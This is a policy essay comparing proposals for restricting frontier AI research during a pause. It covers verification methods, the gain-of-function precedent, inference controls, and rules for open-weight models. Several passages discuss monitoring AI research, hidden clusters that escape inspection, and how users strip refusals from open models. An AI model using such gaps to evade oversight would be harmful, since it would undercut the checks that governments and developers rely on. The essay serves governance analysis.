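The MIRI draft takes the opposite approach to discoveries that advance capabilities. If safety researchers found a much more efficient training method, the openness test would have them publish it so that their employer gained no advantage. Under the MIRI draft, publishing the method would be a violation if the method was prohibited. Openness makes sense if the aim is to weaken the incentive to race, but secrecy makes more sense if the aim is to keep anyone from having the method. A government that adopted both rules would have to decide which took precedence.

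A government could also avoid the distinction by capping a company's total research compute, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes. Auditors would then only have to separate research from serving customers, but safety experiments would use the same compute allowance as capabilities work.

### Six kinds of work under the three tests

Several entries in this table are inferences from each proposal's wording.

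| Work | By topic | By effect | By openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Not named; probably unrestricted | Outside capabilities, unless it improves models | Counts as safety if published |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | New methods restricted if the gain is significant | Capabilities | Counts as safety if published |
| Building evaluations | Not named; exceptions possible for safety evaluations | Depends on whether the company trains on them | Counts if published, but publication may spoil the test |
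| Data filtering | New methods restricted if the gain is significant | Capabilities | Counts if published |
| Chip design | Restricted | Capabilities, if a frontier AI company does it | Would count if published, which is unlikely |
| Protein modelling | Permitted and encouraged | Usually outside capabilities | Would count if published, though it isn't safety work |

Interpretability researchers might study a network for signs of hidden aims and discover that a large part of it does almost nothing, which could help engineers build a cheaper model. Nobody can know this before the experiment, so the effect test works better on finished projects than on plans. The topic test would allow the original study and restrict only a later project to turn the finding into a better training method.

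In **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and others developed the technique partly for safety, to teach models goals that are hard to write down. It also made models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

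The effect test would accurately count such training as capabilities work, but this gives a company under a tight cap a reason to do less of it. The MIRI draft might restrict inventing a better version of the technique, but it treats applying a known version as a training run subject to the compute limits. This is probably the most sensible of the three results.

**Building evaluations.** If software can score a test automatically, the test can also be used for training. A company might write 500 hacking tasks to find out whether its model is dangerous, then use the same tasks in reinforcement learning to make the next model a better hacker. An auditor applying the effect test would have to track how the company used the tasks after writing them. The compute log that Larsen and Dean propose would help, because it would record the datasets used in each research job. Openness works badly for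 evaluations because published questions tend to end up in training data, so a company would need an exception to keep its questions private.

Data filtering can serve either capabilities or safety. A developer might remove badly written pages so that a model learns more from the rest, or remove instructions for growing pathogens so that it learns less about weapons. The code for the two filters could be almost the same. Larsen and Dean list data filtering as capabilities work without separating these purposes, so an auditor applying their list literally would count the pathogen filter against the company's capabilities allowance. A better rule would classify filters by what they remove. The openness test would also need an exception for data filtering, because publishing a list of the removed pages would show people where to find them.

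Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects improvements in data to be hard to define and detect. He suggests that an agreement might instead limit how much training data comes from AI, which models may generate it, or which subjects it covers. Those limits are cruder, but they are based on what the data is, so an inspector would not have to predict how it will affect a model.

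**Chip design and protein modelling** are the clearest cases. More efficient chips need less electricity for the same work, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide, so the MIRI draft restricts them directly. Protein research falls under the exemption for specific applications. A dispute could arise if a network designed for proteins also improved the training of language models, because the exemption covers only research that doesn't advance general abilities.

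### What makes a research rule checkable

In his 2026 paper, Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, lists 28 possible methods for governments to check compliance with research restrictions. He takes no position on which research they should restrict. How well the methods would work depends largely on the research being restricted.

Research is easier to monitor when it needs a lot of compute. Scher cites a study that found developers had produced about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier also have to test at larger scale. Inspectors would have their best chance of detecting small-scale research when someone tried to use a new method in a large, monitored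 run. They could then check whether the method was already known, and automated review could spare them from reading the company's code.

A small field is also easier to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI. The MIRI draft puts the technical staff of the top companies at around 5,000. It would have officials interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Most people also obey the law, and Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

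Automation weakens this advantage. Once AI models can do the research, a secret project needs chips but few experts, and software is easier to copy and hide than a person. Scher sees one benefit, since closely monitoring AI models raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. The leading companies already give parts of their research to models, so a government probably shouldn't rely for long on human experts being scarce.

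How a rule defines restricted research also affects how easily it can be applied. Chip monitors might be able to tell training from inference, but Scher doubts that they could as easily identify research restricted under most realistic definitions. He also thinks the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. This is a serious problem for a test based on effects if officials must approve projects in advance, but a smaller one under Larsen and Dean's plan, in which companies report their compute after using it.

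Scher favours automated reviews of declared companies' code and of what models are asked to do. These could protect trade secrets by passing only suspected violations to human inspectors. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. Data centres unknown to inspectors remain the hardest problem because the reviews would not reach them.

### The gain-of-function pause

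The United States has already tried pausing gain-of-function research, which is defined partly by its effects. This research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In virology, it can mean making a virus more contagious or deadly in order to learn how it might evolve.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding for such work to pause voluntarily. Tests on natural strains could continue unless researchers expected them to have the same effects. The policy defined the restricted research by both the type of virus studied and the predicted effect of the experiment.

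The US pause on funding for gain-of-function research stopped some work that few people had meant to stop. Several of the MERS projects adapted the virus to mice, because scientists needed an animal in which to test drugs and vaccines. This made the virus more harmful in a mammal, so the work fell under the pause. Funding agencies could grant exceptions for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that it had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS.

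Whether the pause covered a project could depend on a prediction of its results, as a dispute in 2016 showed. NIH staff thought the pause might apply to a coronavirus project run by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth argued that its planned hybrids of bat viruses were not covered. NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses involved could not have become the one that causes COVID-19 because they were too distantly related to it. The numerical condition was a good way to handle an uncertain forecast, but it relied on the researchers to report their own results.

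The pause lasted just over three years, until the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it in December 2017 with a review of each project before funding. Officials had not settled whether the research was worth the risk in general. The new framework covered the enhancement of any pathogen likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people, but excluded surveillance and vaccine development.

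President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went much further, defining dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes any disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, with potentially significant consequences for society. The work also had to "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment, weaker protection from vaccines, or the ability to infect new species. The order directed agencies to suspend funding for such research until the government had a new policy.

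Replacing "reasonably anticipated" with "seek or achieve" means the rule could now cover a scientist whose experiment unexpectedly made a bacterium resistant to a drug. This removes the excuse that nobody foresaw the result, but even a careful researcher can't be certain at the start that a project is allowed. A rule on AI research would also have to either cover unexpected results or exempt them.

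The 2014 pause on virus research is most useful as a precedent for exemptions. It covered only three kinds of virus and a few dozen laboratories, yet officials still needed a way to release projects the definition had caught by mistake. AI researchers would need one even more, because their field changes faster. The pause is a much weaker guide to enforcement. It worked by withholding federal money, which most academic virologists depend on. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so a similar pause would have to prohibit the work or restrict the chips.

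### Academic freedom

A ban on teaching and publishing certain ideas conflicts with ordinary scientific freedom and, in the United States, perhaps with the Constitution. The MIRI paper cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, but admits that nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

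Research restrictions would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. In 1946 most nuclear weapons knowledge was already held within a government programme, whereas machine learning methods are in textbooks, public code and university courses. Scher warns that without safeguards, officials could use the verification powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage work they did not mean to restrict.

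Supporters answer that scientists have accepted limits before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The MIRI draft suggests that governments could begin by restricting the funding and publication of AI research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. It also says the restrictions would probably have little effect outside AI.

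Asilomar is good evidence that researchers will sometimes limit their own work, but the biologists helped write those rules, so it is weaker support for letting a director-general change the limits for 30 days without consulting anyone. A cap on frontier companies alone would avoid most of this conflict, since a professor could still study, teach and publish anything.

### Lost safety work

The other main objection is that restricting capabilities research would also stop some of the research needed to make AI safe. Scientists who could go to prison for breaking an unclear rule will probably choose a legally safer topic, even if their original project was allowed. The MERS mice are an example of how a rule meant to reduce a danger can delay the tools for dealing with it.

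The restrictions might also prevent AI models from doing alignment research. OpenAI's former Superalignment team aimed to use models this way, and doing so remains a focus for Anthropic. If better models could solve alignment quickly, a long pause would delay the solution. The MIRI researchers doubt that early models would be capable enough, or that people could trust their work, and they argue that more capable models would be more dangerous.

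That is a good reason not to rely entirely on automated alignment research, but it doesn't show that researchers could do equally well with older models. They could still do a lot of research under the MIRI draft, which would let them experiment on existing models and train new ones within the limits.

The treaty's drafters could protect more of this work by adding safety research to the exemptions in Article VIII. For projects that might also advance capabilities, they could make controlled research the default, so the work could continue under monitoring unless the Research Controls division gave a reason to prohibit it. A deadline for that decision would also help, because waiting a year for an answer would in effect pause the project.

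## Existing models: customers, internal use and open weights

During a pause, safety researchers and everyone else would have to rely on older models, though these could still be very capable. When the pause began, companies would be selling models like GPT-6 Astra, testing unreleased ones and training their successors, and anyone could download the best open-weight models.

A rule therefore needs provisions for four activities: serving customers, internal use, further training, and publishing or copying weights. They differ most in whether a government can later reverse a decision to allow them. It can order a company to stop serving a model, but it can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

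### Serving customers

Nearly every proposal lets companies keep selling their existing models. Rodriguez says that many people hear "slow down AI" and imagine ChatGPT being shut down, although a ban on building anything more powerful would leave it unchanged. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI gives a political reason for leaving existing models available. He expects people, businesses and armed forces to depend more and more on AI, and a pause that shut off the services they use would meet much more opposition.

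The MIRI draft uses continued access to AI chips as an incentive to join. Members could keep running the chips under supervision, while other countries would normally be unable to buy them and might also lose the right to rent them. But if inspectors can't establish that a cluster is doing only permitted work, its owner must switch it off until they can, and customers could lose access to a model that nobody thought was dangerous.

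Selling access to a model also helps other developers catch up, because they can train on its answers. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90–99%, though it still expects people to find ways around them. A coding model also has to show its code and the commands it runs, so a competitor can copy those without seeing the reasoning. A pause that allowed sales would let competitors keep collecting this training data.

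### When inference itself needs control

This permission depends on no existing model being catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

If efficiency triples each year, a run at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would match today's 10^27 FLOP run after roughly 6.3 years. If existing models doubled the speed of that progress by automating research, efficiency would rise ninefold a year and the wait would fall to roughly 3.1 years, without anyone exceeding the ceiling.

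Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model also covers a model that someone could modify to cause a catastrophe, or to help build another model that would. Testers would then have to examine modified versions as well as the original, but they could never try every modification.

The evidence on AI-led research comes mostly from the companies. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Agents would be doing three-quarters of the work if those days were equally valuable, but they probably aren't, since an agent can spend a day on something a good researcher would have skipped. OpenAI also does the counting itself. METR, an outside organisation, found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but it relied on Anthropic's data. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and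 Ford, 2026) calls OpenAI's latest evidence similar but less alarming. It adds that, depending on whom one asks, a model might be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as early as next summer.

None of this shows that a model can already do AI research without people. But Scher and colleagues would control inference before that point, once a model could "substantially automate" AI development. A doubling in speed seems substantial, even if AI caused most rather than all of it. If a pause like the one they propose began now, it should probably include some control of inference at the leading companies. Governments would need to measure automation themselves, because a company may want to impress investors with its automation and reassure regulators about it.

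Barnett describes two ways to control inference. Monitors could look for prohibited work, such as weapons development or AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models. Looking for prohibited work means examining what people ask a model to do, which many customers would resent. Checking the model is less intrusive, but it doesn't prevent people from using an approved model for AI research if the model is good at it.

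A waiting period is a much milder control. During Anthropic's waiting period, even exempt safety research can use the new model only after the company confirms that the model is safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

### Updating an old model

A ban on all further training would stop developers from repairing the models they sell. If customers found that a model gave useful advice on growing a pathogen, its developer might need to retrain it to refuse.

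The MIRI draft allows this, because a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. By the usual formula, that is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, which should be ample for most repairs but is also enough to teach a model new skills. A rule could instead allow larger updates only for repairs, but then someone would have to judge the purpose of each update.

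### Why published weights are different

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can close the model again once its weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, wrote the framework together.

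After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see who is using the model or what for. Users can train away the model's refusals and share the altered version, so one person's work can reach many others. They can also weaken the safeguards by accident, since even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does this. A company can fix a flaw in a closed model for every customer at once, but a fix for an open model works only if the people running it choose to install it.

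The third test activity, fine-tuning an open-weight model on eight H100s, uses a millionth of the compute of the large pretraining run, so a limit on large runs would not cover it. Inspectors could not find it by looking for chips either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Hundreds of thousands of the rest, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Even 200,000 such chips would make 25,000 clusters of eight.

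The hardware needs of the largest models offer some protection. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of compute and skill. Most individuals lack those resources, but a government or a serious criminal organisation could have them.

### Four rules for open weights

| Rule | Copies people already have | New releases | Main gap |
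|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | Free to use and modify, within the general limits on training | Allowed if the training was legal | Assumes that every legal model is safe to publish |
| Ban on new releases above a threshold | Unaffected | Prohibited above the threshold | Theft; earlier releases |
| Duties on hosts and large modifiers | Covered on public sites and rented machines | Allowed, with checks | Copies on private machines |
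| Limits on further training | Free to use; large modifications prohibited | Covered only by other rules | Small modifications, including the removal of safeguards |

Giving open models no special treatment is simple, and it works if the ceiling on training compute is low enough. A model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to be dangerous today, whether or not its weights are public. At a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP the rule is much harder to defend, because a developer could legally publish a model about as large as today's frontier models. Amodei's proposal would cover companies at or near the frontier and let regulators decide where that begins. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* concludes that the regulators' decision will determine whether open-source developers have to comply.

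*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that proposals to **ban new releases** of weights for sufficiently powerful systems have circulated widely, including one for the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. It also cites a poll in which AI experts were split on banning future open models, even when the question assumed that the models could be used to create weapons of mass destruction.

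The threshold could rest on compute or on capability. Tse and colleagues want testing to be required at a lower level of capability for open releases than for closed ones, since the developer of a closed model can still monitor users or withdraw it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours several tiers of openness, with more access to models that their developers have shown to be safe. Tiers would allow some capable models to be released under conditions, but they would require safety evidence that testers can't yet reliably provide.

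Another way to set the threshold is by marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about hands-on biology that could matter for weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so by this standard the release added little risk.

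Under a marginal-risk standard, every release raises the baseline for the next. The standard might not block any of ten releases that each add very little risk, even if their combined risk is large. A pause also needs a fixed risk limit that applies to every release, whatever others have already published.

**Duties on hosts and large modifiers** would apply to websites that distribute weights, cloud companies that rent out chips and anyone who retrains a model on a large scale. A host might have to remove versions made for crime, and a cloud company might have to check its customers' identities. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such identity checks. The EU's rule for substantially modified models already puts duties on large modifiers. These measures would reach most businesses and careless users, but people who run a model on their own machines would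 escape the hosts' checks.

The MIRI draft addresses weights that are already public by limiting further training. This should prevent the biggest gains in ability, but it doesn't stop people from removing a model's refusals, which takes far less training than adding major new abilities.

A release ban would work best alongside a limit on further training, since the ban would limit which models people can download and the training limit would restrict how they can modify those models. Duties on hosts would also help, but they would be a poor substitute for either measure.

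### How far behind are open models?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. That gap only partly matches the one between open and closed models. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

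Seven months may understate the lag, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's estimate adds two months for this. Seven to nine months seems a reasonable guess for open models too, though the lag will vary by skill. The biology test suggests that the gap can be almost zero on some dangerous subjects.

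Suppose a pause bound only the leading closed developers for a year. If open developers kept up their usual pace, they would catch up after seven to nine months and be three to five months ahead by the end. They would probably slow down after catching up, because they would no longer have a better model to learn from. Chinese developers would also be short of chips. ChinaTalk reports that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute.

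Even so, if a pause bound only the leading developers for much more than a year, the developers it exempted would take the lead. If they published their weights, everyone would have a model at least as capable as the ones the pause had stopped. Similarly, Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think that if both countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years.

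The lag is useful because closed models show what open models will probably be able to do several months later. If tests showed that a closed model could carry out serious cyberattacks, governments would have roughly that long to strengthen defences and prohibit the release of an open equivalent. This works only if companies report what their unreleased models can do.

### Should open models be exempt?

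The strongest argument for an exemption is that some interpretability and alignment research requires direct access to a model's parameters, which companies don't sell. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model, and can attack it with the same tools criminals would use. A pause meant to give safety research time to catch up would defeat its own purpose if it left most safety researchers without good models to study.

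Competition is another reason, since a pause could leave smaller firms even more dependent on a few large companies. Open models also help people whom those companies serve badly. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records elsewhere, and speakers of a less common language can adapt one themselves. Security teams can use open models to look for flaws in their own networks.

In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), software engineer Jake Gold goes beyond asking for an exemption and calls for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He argues that this would slow development. Presumably companies would invest less in a model that rivals could copy on the day of its release. But the law would not apply to internal models, so a company could keep its best model private and use it to build the next. The law would also make every publicly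 available model impossible to recall.

The reply to the research argument is that a ban on new releases would leave researchers with all the open models that already exist. Developers could also let outside researchers study newer weights on secure machines. Research would be slower this way, and the companies would have some control over who studies their models, so a government or university would be a better host. Competition and access are harder to protect with this arrangement, since a small firm needs a model it can use in its own product.

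How much these losses matter depends on the danger a pause is meant to prevent. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights raises that risk more than releasing a closed model does. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control could therefore accept a fairly broad exemption for today's open models. But if a model could automate AI research, publishing its weights would make it nearly impossible to control who used it for that. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very probably run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. Even people who value openness highly should therefore want an exemption to end well below that level of ability.

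### Models that are finished or half-trained

A company may also have finished models that it has not released. Under a rule that limits only training, these count as existing models, and the company could sell them or use them in its research. The reason for allowing existing models is that they seem safe after wide use, which applies less well to a model that has not been widely used outside the company.

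It would be better to treat an unreleased model as new. The company could store it securely and let evaluators test it before anyone used it for other work. Amodei's proposed law includes a power to block internal use, which could enforce this. According to Hashim and colleagues, California's latest proposals include emergency shutdowns. These might help if a problem appeared only after a model was in use.

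Stopping a training run partway through is harder than postponing one that hasn't started, as Anthropic did, because it leaves a partly trained model. Under the MIRI draft, a government that discovers a run above the limits must halt and report it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Suppose a run of 10^27 FLOP stops when it is 60% complete. Training the saved model has already taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP, 600 times the ceiling. The draft doesn't specify whether the company may keep that model, run it or give it a small amount of post-training.

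The draft is also unclear about smaller runs that are under way when the treaty takes effect. For example, a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP might be half complete. If it counts as one new run, it is below the ceiling and can continue with the inspectors' approval. But the draft treats any training of "an AI created before this Agreement" as post-training. If a half-trained model counts as such an AI, the remaining 4 × 10^23 FLOP is four times the post-training limit. A sentence in the definitions could settle this.

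Any exemption for finished models also gives companies a reason to finish quickly. A treaty would take months or years to negotiate, and developers could use that time to complete as many training runs as possible. Governments could prevent this by treating any model finished after the pause was announced as new. Developers would then have to plan before the detailed rules were written, so the announcement would at least need to state which training runs it covered.
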